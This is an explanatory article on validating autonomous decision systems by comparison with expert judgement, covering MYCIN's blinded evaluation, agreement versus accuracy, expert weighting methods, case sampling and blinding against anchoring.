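# Validating autonomous systems by comparing their decisions with expert judgement

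## What it means to validate a machine's decisions by expert judgement

Validation checks whether a finished system does the job its users need done. *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) distinguishes it from verification, which checks that software matches its specification, because a program can match its specification exactly and still make poor decisions. For an autonomous system, which selects and carries out decisions without a person approving each one, validation mainly means assessing how good those decisions are. Some decisions can be checked against later events, as a forecast of rain can be checked the next day. Often no later event can show whether a program made the right decision about whether a patient may go on taking a drug, or which of two aircraft should turn. Developers of such programs instead ask people who make the same decisions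 for a living what they would have decided, or what they think of the program's decision.

The expert panel is the group of experts whose judgements count. Whoever runs the study uses those judgements to derive a reference standard, the answer used to score each of the machine's decisions. Experts often differ, so many studies add adjudication, in which the experts who disagree, or a further expert, settle on one answer.

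### When outcomes cannot settle the matter

An outcome is what happened as a result of a decision, measured independently of anyone's opinion of it. A usable outcome is better evidence than an opinion, but many outcomes come too late to use. For example, a cholesterol drug renewed today may prevent a heart attack ten years from now.

Other outcomes are too rare to measure easily. Suppose an assessor wants to show that a system which renews prescriptions seriously harms fewer than one patient in 10,000. If the true rate of serious harm is p, the probability of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n exceeds roughly 3/p. The assessor therefore needs about 30,000 requests without a single serious harm to be 95% confident, and more if any occurs. Driving requires even more testing. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Literature Review of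 Validation Methods for AI Systems*, cite an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that it would take 275 million test miles to show that a self-driving car is less prone to fatal accidents than human drivers are. Collecting this much data also exposes the public to an unproven system before it has been validated.

Even a prompt and common outcome may be impossible to attribute to the decision. The developers of MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics to physicians, considered scoring it by whether patients recovered. They gave up the idea because, as *The Problem of Evaluation* explains, some patients die of severe infection under the best available treatment, and some improve on the wrong drug. Scoring by the organism that the laboratory eventually found was no better. If a program recommends drugs that cover the four likely bacteria, and the culture turns up a rare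 fifth that no specialist expected, it is hard to call the recommendation wrong. Some decisions also bring about the outcome by which people later judge them. O'Keefe and O'Leary imagine a bank whose expert predicts that a company will be in poor shape in a year. The bank withdraws its support, and a year later the company is in poor shape, perhaps because of the withdrawal.

Some decisions also have several defensible answers. Two physicians may choose different antibiotics for the same patient, and the outcome may not show that either was wrong. MYCIN's developers openly accepted that the program would count as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if the program and the experts both turned out to be wrong.

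### Agreement, accuracy, outcome and trust

That definition of "correct" is honest but easy to forget. Take a system that receives requests to renew prescriptions and either approves each one or refers it to a physician, much like the one whose trial terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A physician decides the same 100 requests, and in 94 of them the two make the same choice. Their agreement, the share of cases in which two deciders choose the same or an equivalent option, is 94%. Medical papers usually call this concordance. (If each approves nine requests in ten, chance alone would produce 82%, which is why researchers also report chance-corrected agreement, such as Cohen's kappa.)

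Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, which the 94% agreement rate does not measure. One of the 94 requests on which the system and the physician agreed might be for metformin, a diabetes drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The patient's latest blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, but neither the system nor the physician takes account of it, and both wrongly approve the request. Such a case is plausible because, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), clinicians covering a queue of refill requests frequently approve them with limited review of recent laboratory results.

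Among the six disagreements, the system may have referred a patient because of a drug interaction that the physician overlooked, and the comparison counts this as an error by the system. O'Keefe and O'Leary report that in a number of test cases for a personnel selection system, the earlier expert had missed or misread something and the system had made the correct decision. So when the reference standard comes from experts, a reported "accuracy of 94%" is the system's rate of agreement with those experts.

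Outcomes do not always match either one. The metformin patient may be unharmed because a hospital stops the drug the following week. Another patient may have a rare reaction even though renewing the drug was right given everything anyone could have known. Over thousands of patients, better decisions should produce better outcomes, but the outcome of a single case is weak evidence about the decision.

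Trust is people's attitude towards the system, and it depends on more than the quality of the decisions. O'Keefe and O'Leary, who call it credibility, warn that users may not believe in a valid system and may believe too much in a bad one because it has a beautiful interface. A physician was still reviewing every refill in Utah's renewal pilot when the state's medical board urged the state to suspend it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

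Some developers instead want a system to be aligned with a given expert or group of experts, meaning that its choices closely follow their preferences. A physician, for example, might want a system that refers patients as cautiously as she does, whether or not her caution is justified.

### Three ways to use the experts

In the simplest design, experts decide the same cases as the machine without seeing its answers, and the evaluator counts how often the choices match. The machine's answers therefore cannot sway the experts. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-based clinical decision support recommendations with infectious disease specialists*, a study of this general kind from Lima, compared an AI antibiotic adviser's recommendations with the treatments that physicians prescribed for bloodstream infections, and found 96.1% concordance, with a kappa of 0.70. O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that this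 design assumes the expert is always right, so every difference counts as an error by the machine. But the same physician might decide the same case differently next month, which makes some disagreement unavoidable. How often an expert gives the same judgement on the same case at another time is called within-expert consistency.

Experts can instead rate the machine's decisions. An acceptability rating is an expert's judgement that a decision is good enough, whether or not the expert would have made it. For example, a physician who would have approved a renewal may still accept a cautious referral. This method suits decisions with several defensible answers. It is also the task that developers can most easily give to a model judge, an AI model that grades decisions in place of an expert. But raters may see the machine's answer before forming their own view, and it is easy to accept a reasonable-looking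 answer too readily. A 75% approval rate could also be good or bad, depending on how often the same raters would approve a competent colleague's decisions.

In a blinded comparison, experts who took no part in the decisions judge a mixture of machine and human decisions without knowing which is which. O'Keefe and O'Leary call this arrangement a Turing test. Blinding, more generally, means hiding from an expert which decision came from the machine, or what the machine decided. The blinded comparison does not assume that the human is correct, since the judges can mark the physician down as readily as the machine. It also takes more work, because it needs extra time from experts who ideally had no hand in building the system, and someone has to put every decision into a common format so that style does not reveal which ones came from the machine.

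### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

MYCIN's developers adopted this design after two unblinded studies discouraged them. In the first, five Stanford faculty members and fellows reviewed the program's advice on 15 cases of bacteraemia, an infection of the bloodstream. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, reviewed its advice on 15 patients. Approval was about 75% in both studies. The team had wanted 90% before any clinical use, but did not know how high a rating anyone could achieve. The reviewers also knew that they were judging a computer, and some judged it more harshly for that reason. One doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

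Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, describe the study that followed. A physician who did not know the program's methods picked ten patients with infectious meningitis from hospital records, choosing cases that were varied and hard to diagnose. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the point of treatment. They gave the summaries to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient's own doctors had given was the tenth prescription for each case.

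Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then received the summaries and the 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format. They did not know who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. For each case they were to write down their own choice, then class every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. Yu and colleagues counted both equivalent and alternative prescriptions as acceptable and scored each prescriber out of 80.

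| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight evaluators, of 10 | Cases with a treatable pathogen left uncovered, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
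| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The specialists found the program's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their ratings. They also rated the humans' prescriptions, on the same cases and with the same form, and the five faculty specialists they rated averaged 55.5%. The program's score is therefore better than it looks alone, since any strictness in the ratings applied to the humans too. A student and a resident both scored well below the faculty average, so the ratings followed expertise at least roughly.

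The best score was only 65% because the evaluators disagreed among themselves. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin for meningococcal meningitis, and four evaluators had chosen the same. The other four had chosen penicillin with chloramphenicol, and they rated penicillin alone as not acceptable. Anyone who prescribed penicillin alone would therefore have got four marks out of eight, however sound their reasoning. Such splits were common. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives the results of a later reanalysis of the ratings by Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group. Two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time, and 53 of the 100 prescriptions had the approval of three to five of the eight evaluators. In 22 instances an evaluator had even given different marks to identical drug treatments for the same patient, apparently because the doses differed,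 although the instructions were to ignore doses.

Letsinger also scored the evaluators' own choices, wherever they matched a prescription on the list, using the other evaluators' ratings. Their mean was 69.9%, compared with MYCIN's 65%, and half of them did better than MYCIN. The developers suspected that the evaluators had an unfair advantage, because they could have turned the page and read the ten prescriptions before making their own choices. That may well explain the higher scores, but nobody tested it.

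The study supports the conclusion that MYCIN's prescriptions were about as acceptable as those of Stanford specialists. MYCIN led the best of them by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report (F = 3.29, p < 0.01) rejects the hypothesis that the evaluators rated all ten prescribers equally, which is unsurprising because one of them was a student. It does not show that MYCIN was better than the faculty. The study also used only ten cases, all of them difficult, and Yu and colleagues expected more consensus on routine ones.

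The last column of the table records whether the drugs would have worked against the organism later found responsible, so it does not depend on the evaluators' opinions. MYCIN passed in every case, but so did Faculty 5, whom the evaluators rated lowest of the specialists, while Faculty 1, the highest-rated human, failed in one. The patients' own doctors also passed in every case, partly because they prescribed broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Both the evaluators' ratings and the last column are needed, since a drug that kills the organism may still be a careless choice.

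### Expert opinion among other methods of validation

Myllyaho and colleagues reviewed 90 papers published between 2001 and 2020 on the validation of practical AI systems, and sorted the methods into four groups. In a trial, the complete system runs in its real setting or a close copy of it. In a simulation, the system or a virtual version of it runs in an artificial environment. Model-centred validation examines the AI model by itself, for instance by testing it on data held back from training or by slightly altering its inputs. Expert opinion relies on someone outside the development team, typically a specialist in the application field. Trials appeared in 55 of the papers, simulation in 31, model-centred validation in 15 and expert opinion in three, two of which used no other method.

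The methods catch different faults. Trials expose problems between components that testing each part alone would miss, but they are laborious. Simulation lets developers test dangerous situations safely, but the simulated world must resemble the real one. Developers of a service robot for the elderly ran it through set tasks in a laboratory, and discovered only in later tests that people responded to its invitation to "touch me" by touching it anywhere except on the screen. Inspecting the model shows whether it copes with similar data, but not whether the whole system works in use. Experts are good at judging which failures matter. In one of the three papers, fire officers went through example scenarios for a system that helps to manage emergency resources, and told the developers which delays and deficits were acceptable. However, a short session with an expert may not cover the situation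 in which the system fails.

The count of three papers in 90 understates how common the method is. The search terms came largely from software engineering, and only seven of the papers concerned medicine. The other methods also involve expert judgement. For example, Myllyaho and colleagues describe one study as a trial of a game that helps to screen children for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. That study compared the game's predictions with medical diagnoses, which are clinicians' judgements. Similarly, a model-centred test on held-back data measures agreement with whoever labelled the data.

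## Stating the claim and choosing the experts

Before recruiting experts, an evaluator has to write down the claim the comparison should establish, because it determines which experts to invite and what to ask them. A developer may claim that a system decides as well as a typical practitioner, makes acceptable decisions, decides as a particular person would, or is safe to run without review.

### What each claim needs

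To show that the program that renews prescriptions decides as well as a typical physician, the evaluator should compare it with physicians who handle refill requests in ordinary practice. They should decide the same requests as the program, with the records and the few minutes they usually have. Someone else must then mark both sets of decisions, because using the physicians' own answers as the standard would count every difference as the program's error. Blinded specialists can do the marking, as in the MYCIN study, but their marks can show only that specialists think the program is as good as a typical physician. Showing that it is as good requires data on patient outcomes, or some other check that does not rely on opinion.

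Matching typical practitioners may also be a low standard. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in eight, with no difference in the other 65. In fields like these, a program could match the typical practitioner and still do worse than a simple formula.

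A claim that the program's decisions are acceptable is about people's opinions, so a panel can supply all the evidence. The claim must specify whose opinions count, since a pharmacist might accept a renewal that a kidney specialist would not. Supporting it also requires knowing how often the same raters accept the decisions of competent colleagues, a figure missing from MYCIN's first two studies.

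If a clinic wants a program that decides as one particular physician would, she is the only expert it needs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built a battlefield-triage programme around a claim of this kind. The physician decides a set of cases that the developers did not use to build the program, and decides some of them again weeks later so that they can measure her within-expert consistency. Comparing the program's decisions with hers is enough to test this claim, but it does not show that the program is accurate. In a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein recount, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's policy without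 the clinician's lapses. When such a model and its clinician disagree, the clinician is more often wrong.

A panel of experts cannot establish on its own that a program is safe to run unreviewed, because safety depends on how often the program will cause harm. The evidence has to include outcomes from a great many real requests, like the 30,000 in the earlier example, and from the patients the program will serve. It also has to show that someone will notice when drugs, guidelines or patients change. Kahneman and Klein agree that an algorithm that replaces human judgement needs continuous monitoring, and they warn that people become less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions. Experts can help by identifying which errors would be serious, but a program that agrees with them in 99% of cases could still make a fatal mistake in the rest.

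### When experts deserve to be a standard

An evaluator who treats experts' answers as correct needs a reason to think those experts are usually right. Kahneman had long documented errors in professional judgement, while Klein had studied people who decide well under pressure, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer cues that reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen next. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

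Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Infections produce early signs in infants, and a nurse who suspects an infection soon sees the result of the blood test. Researchers found nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before the tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but when the researchers interviewed them about particular infants, they described a set of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital.

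Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition. Over many years of research, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Feedback is also poor, since a ten-year forecast can't be checked for ten years. Even if a program agreed perfectly with a panel of such forecasters, that would not show it could predict these events.

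Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches appeared to be correct.

The conditions apply to tasks rather than to whole professions. James Shanteau's 1992 review of the evidence on occupations listed nurses, physicians and auditors among both those who perform well and those who perform poorly. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable and bad at spotting fraud. An air traffic controller who misjudges a turn can see two aircraft converging within minutes, but a physician who wrongly renews a prescription may never hear of it, because the patient turns up months later at a different hospital. The physician could be an excellent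 diagnostician and still be a doubtful standard for renewals. Asking her how sure she is would not help much, because people cannot reliably tell their sound intuitions from their unsound ones.

These conditions are hardest to check when outcomes are missing, which is also when evaluators most need experts. To find out whether an environment is regular, someone has to compare cues with outcomes. Evaluators can partly address this problem by testing the experts on similar questions with known answers.

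### Credentials and performance

Evaluators usually choose experts by qualifications, experience and reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well this works in six workshops with 123 people from medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. The participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately scored everyone, themselves included, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would answer factual questions in their field. They largely agreed about who the leading experts were, and gave higher scores to people with more years of experience. Everyone then answered five to ten questions with known answers. Participants' status among their peers did not correlate significantly with their accuracy in any of the workshops.

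That does not quite show that status is worthless. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so only a fairly strong correlation could have reached significance. In four of the six workshops, higher-status experts tended to be somewhat more accurate in the final round of answers. The pooled correlation across all six, weighted by group size, weakly favours higher-status experts, at about 0.18. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar pattern among 76 people who answered questions in a study of the Great Barrier Reef. Title, age, employer and past advisory work made no clear difference to performance, although there was some evidence that people who had published at least one paper or report judged their own uncertainty better. Another drawback of choosing experts by credentials, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*,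 is that it tends to fill panels with older people, and often with men.

Credentials are still useful for excluding people who cannot do the task. MYCIN's evaluators rated the medical student's prescriptions far below the faculty's. But the evaluator has to test qualified people to choose among them or to give some more weight than others.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model uses such a test to weight experts' judgements. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that experts answer both target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins, and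 over many questions the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit those percentages. If sₖ is the share of the N true answers that fell into bin k, and pₖ the share that should have, the analyst computes 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ), and the score is the probability of a value at least that large in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A low score means bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the misfit. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It is the average of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ) over the questions, where rₖ is the fraction of the plausible interval that bin k covers. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

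Suppose two physicians, A and B, answer ten seed questions, such as how many of a clinic's metformin patients had a kidney test last year. Both put their medians in the middle of the plausible interval, but B gives narrower ranges.

| | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| 90% range | middle 50% of the interval | middle 30% of the interval |
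| Information | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.011 |
| Weight | 96% | 4% |

Physician B is twice as informative but overconfident, since half of the true answers fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained 90% of them. The analyst uses the weights to average the two physicians' answers to the target questions. In practice, experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined answer score best on the seed questions.

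Expert B resembles many real experts. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies with about 320 experts and found that only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05. In one of the studies, on invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine well-qualified experts had scores ranging from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

The seed questions must be close to the real task, because performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in the expert's field. There must also be enough of them, though each one takes up the experts' time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Robert Clemen's view that Cooke's model probably needs more than ten. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of AI models taking a multiple-choice test, and the panel's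 accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty.

The calibration score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. If eight questions ask for the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, and attacks rose everywhere, an expert can miss all eight because of one surprise. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which the score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when the questions were related, at a threshold that should have rejected 5%.

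Critics also doubt that the weights improve the combined answer. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), early comparisons with equal weighting measured success by the model's own score, computed on the same seed questions that had set the weights. When analysts later set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, though still by the model's own measure. The weights also tend to concentrate on very few experts. In 15 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, one version of the model gave all the weight to a single expert, so the rest of the panel had no effect on the combined answer. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights without the cut-off clearly beat equal weights on new questions, while weights with the optimised cut-off gained little or nothing, which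 is a reason to leave the cut-off out.

The model is also difficult to use for validating decisions because it scores estimates of quantities, and a physician who approves or refers a request gives no percentiles. The evaluator must either ask for probabilities instead or assume that people who estimate well also decide well.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio

When no suitable question has a known answer, an evaluator can still check whether an expert's judgements have the properties that good judgements must have. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, named two: an expert should judge different cases differently and similar cases similarly. They combined these in a ratio, which divides the expert's discrimination between cases by the expert's inconsistency on repeated cases. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) explain in *Criteria for performance evaluation*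 that, for numerical ratings, discrimination is the mean square between cases and inconsistency is the mean square between repeats of the same case, as in an analysis of variance.

Suppose that three physicians rate the risk of three renewal requests from 0 to 10, and rate them again a month later.

| | Physician A | Physician B | Physician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 2, 3 | 4, 7 | 8, 9 |
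| Doubtful request | 5, 6 | 6, 3 | 5, 6 |
| Dangerous request | 8, 9 | 5, 8 | 2, 3 |
| Discrimination | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Inconsistency | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio | 36 | 0.44 | 36 |

Physician A's average ratings for the three requests are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5. Their squared distances from the overall mean of 5.5 add up to 18. Multiplying this by the two ratings per request and dividing by two, one less than the number of requests, gives 18 again. Each pair of ratings differs by one point, which contributes 0.5 to the inconsistency, so the average over the three requests is also 0.5. Physician B hardly distinguishes the requests and changes her mind about all of them, so her ratio is below one.

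Physician C has the risks exactly backwards but scores as well as A. Weiss and colleagues accept this objection. They write that a good judge will have a high ratio, but a high ratio does not guarantee good judgement, because someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can also score highly. The ratio also requires numerical judgements that people can sensibly repeat, which rules out some tasks and makes the ratio hard to use for others if the expert remembers the case.

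Weiss and colleagues tested the ratio on tasks with known answers. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, rankings by the ratio and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.46, and for 12 golfers putting at a target the correlation was 0.68. Closeness to the group's average answer did better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89, but this works only if the group is reasonably good at the task. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. The groups' ratios did not differ significantly, nor did the ratios rise with flight experience. Either the ratio failed to detect the pilots' expertise or the pilots had little of it for this task, and without known answers it is hard to say which. The ratio is therefore safer for screening out erratic judges like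 B than for picking out the best.

### Experts compared with ordinary drivers

Car makers sometimes have to choose between experts and ordinary users. They must show that a driver-assistance system is controllable, meaning that the driver can cope when it fails or reaches its limits. Under the RESPONSE 3 Code of Practice, 20 ordinary drivers face such a situation, and the system passes if they all cope. If only 85% of all drivers could cope, 20 out of 20 would succeed with probability 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, so a pass is good evidence that more than 85% can. Showing 99% in the same way would take 299 drivers. The code also permits expert review, which would be much cheaper if a few experts could replace many drivers. However, it does not specify how to make such a review precise enough.

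Galaske, Farid and Bengler (2014), in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, compared experts with non-experts in a BMW driving simulator. The experts were 19 BMW employees who had taken part in earlier controllability assessments, and the non-experts were 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance. All participants faced the same four situations. In two of them, automated steering pulled the car to the right on a straight road. In the other two, the car drove itself while the driver did a task on a screen, until a warning sounded and the driver had to brake for an obstacle. Participants then faced the four situations again, unannounced, and rated all eight events on a scale of disturbance.

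If there is one correct rating, better judges should cluster more closely around it, but the spread of the two groups' ratings differed significantly in only one of the eight situations. Repetition also affected both groups about equally, although one might expect experts to have seen such faults before and to stick to their first rating. The experts were more critical in all eight situations, significantly so in three. They may have recognised dangers that the others missed, or people who assess safety for a living may prefer to be cautious. There was no true value to check the ratings against, so either explanation is possible.

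Galaske and colleagues concluded that an expert review of this kind needs at least as many participants as a test on ordinary drivers. Their study is too small to rule out a moderate difference in precision. It also concerns relative expertise, since BMW's experts were counted as experts because they had done the work before, and nobody had measured how well they did it. A claim about controllability concerns ordinary drivers, and many experts have had advanced training in handling a car, so their own success at the wheel would be weak evidence of the public's. A possible remedy is to standardise how the experts judge, and Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues developed a rating scheme for this purpose in *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*.

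### Conflicts of interest and shared habits

All 19 of those experts worked for a company that was developing driver-assistance systems. *Factors affecting expert performance in bid evaluation* lists conflicts of interest among the reasons why qualified experts make biased decisions. Reviewers paid by the developer, such as the company-employed physicians who review renewals in Utah, have a clear conflict. Experts who could lose their jobs to the system, on the other hand, have a reason to find fault with it. Blinding helps reduce both biases, but only while the experts cannot guess which decisions are the machine's. It doesn't stop a developer from picking experts already known to favour its approach, so someone independent of the developer should choose the panel.

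Experts with no stake in the result may still share habits. *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes*, a paper on animal cognition, warns that a small group of closely associated researchers can easily arrive at the same opinion without realising it, and see a familiar pattern in random noise. Shared habits could have changed the result in the meningitis case, where MYCIN's evaluators split four to four over penicillin alone. If all eight had come from a hospital where everyone added chloramphenicol, penicillin alone would probably have scored zero out of eight. A panel from a hospital with the opposite habit would have given it full marks, and the unanimity of either panel would have looked reassuring.

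Adding more experts from the same hospital would not show how practice differs elsewhere, even if it made the majority vote more accurate. The evaluator has to recruit from several institutions, find out where practice differs, and report results for each school of practice as well as overall. A panel from one institution is the right choice only when the claim is about that institution, for example that a program will renew prescriptions as a particular clinic's physicians do.

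## Choosing the cases and keeping the experts' judgement independent

Even a good panel gives a misleading result if the evaluator picks the wrong cases or lets the machine's answers influence the experts. To find out how often a renewal program and a physician agree in everyday work, the evaluator should use consecutive cases, meaning every request that arrives from a set date until there are enough, so that nobody can leave out the awkward ones. A random sample from a longer period also prevents this, and depends less on which illnesses are common in a particular week.

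Volunteers are a weaker substitute. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that questions patients before an urgent-care appointment, on 100 volunteers at a Boston clinic. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to take part. About half of the volunteers were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits. Older patients often take more medications and have more complicated medical histories, so the results may not hold for them.

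### Everyday samples and enriched samples

High agreement in everyday work can hide failure on the cases that matter most. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prescription renewal requests are critical, for example because the patient's kidneys are failing or a new drug interacts with the old one. If the program and the physician make the same decision on every routine request but on only half of the critical ones, they still agree on 95% of all requests.

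| Requests | Number | Same decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Critical | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

If the physician referred 50 of the critical requests and approved everything else, a program that approved every request without reading it would get this score.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) discourages reporting overall agreement alone. In one of its examples, a new test agrees with an older one on 96.5% of 572 people, yet is positive for only 40 of the 59 people who tested positive on the older one. Agreement also depends on who is in the sample. In another example, adding more healthy people raises overall agreement from 95.9% to 97.5% and lowers agreement on positives from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test has changed. An agreement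 rate from one clinic may therefore not apply to another with sicker patients.

Consecutive cases also give imprecise results for rare decisions. Only about 20 of 200 consecutive renewal requests would be critical. If the program and the physician agreed on ten of those, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate would run from 27% to 73%, too wide to be much use. The evaluator can instead search the records for 200 critical requests. Agreement on 100 of them would give an interval from 43% to 57%. A sample with extra cases of a rare kind is called an enriched sample, and it is often the only practical way to test rare decisions where mistakes are serious.

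An enriched sample does not directly measure everyday agreement. With 200 critical requests and 200 routine ones, overall agreement in this example would be 75%, compared with 95% when the two groups are weighted by their everyday shares (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%). The evaluator should report the groups separately or weight them this way. The evaluator should also define "critical" from the facts of the request before running the program, so that nobody can adjust the definition to suit the results. The sample should include doubtful cases as well as obvious ones. The FDA warns that a test looks better than it is when a study includes very healthy and very sick patients but leaves out those in between.

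### Keeping the expert and the machine apart

The expert and the machine should decide from the same information. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 79 randomly selected emergency patients. All three received the same extracts from the medical record at three stages: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward. On arrival, o1 listed the right diagnosis or something very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% for the better of the two physicians. By admission, that physician had reached 75.9%. If the physician had worked from the admission notes and the model from the arrival notes, the physician would have scored about ten points higher than the model. One drawback of written extracts is that they don't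 test how well physicians question patients.

The expert should also record a decision before seeing the machine's, because an expert who adopts the machine's error turns a disagreement into an agreement. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% correctly when it was wrong. This pull towards an answer already seen is called anchoring, and it also affects people who know about AI's faults. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI could consult ChatGPT's advice if they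 wished. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

Both experiments used planted errors, and the effect may be smaller in ordinary practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, some doctors received an AI's report before the consultation. A classifier could not reliably tell their notes from those of other doctors, which is evidence against their copying the report wholesale. However, a doctor who takes only a diagnosis from the AI may still write a note that looks like any other, so this check could miss the influence that matters here.

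The machine must not have access to the expert's answer either. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, set up a version of GPT-4 to analyse cases independently of the clinician. But in a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first.

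If other experts then mark the decisions, hiding which ones came from the system takes some work. AMIE's lists of diagnoses tended to be longer than the clinicians', so Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues cut both to the same length, and used a language model to put both treatment plans into the same template. They checked that the meaning was unchanged, and asked the raters to guess the source of each answer. The raters were right 59% of the time, which was not clearly better than the 50% expected from chance.

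A low share of correct guesses doesn't prove that raters couldn't tell the sources apart. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), physicians compared an AI's discussions of difficult published cases with those of human experts, and identified the source correctly only 26% of the time. That is well below chance, so they may have noticed a difference but mistaken one source for the other. A rater prejudiced against AI would then have marked down the human. The share of correct guesses is also harder to interpret when raters can answer "can't tell". One of the two raters in the emergency study gave that answer for 83.5% of the lists and identified 14.8% correctly. If both figures are shares of all the lists, about nine in ten of the guesses that rater did make were right.

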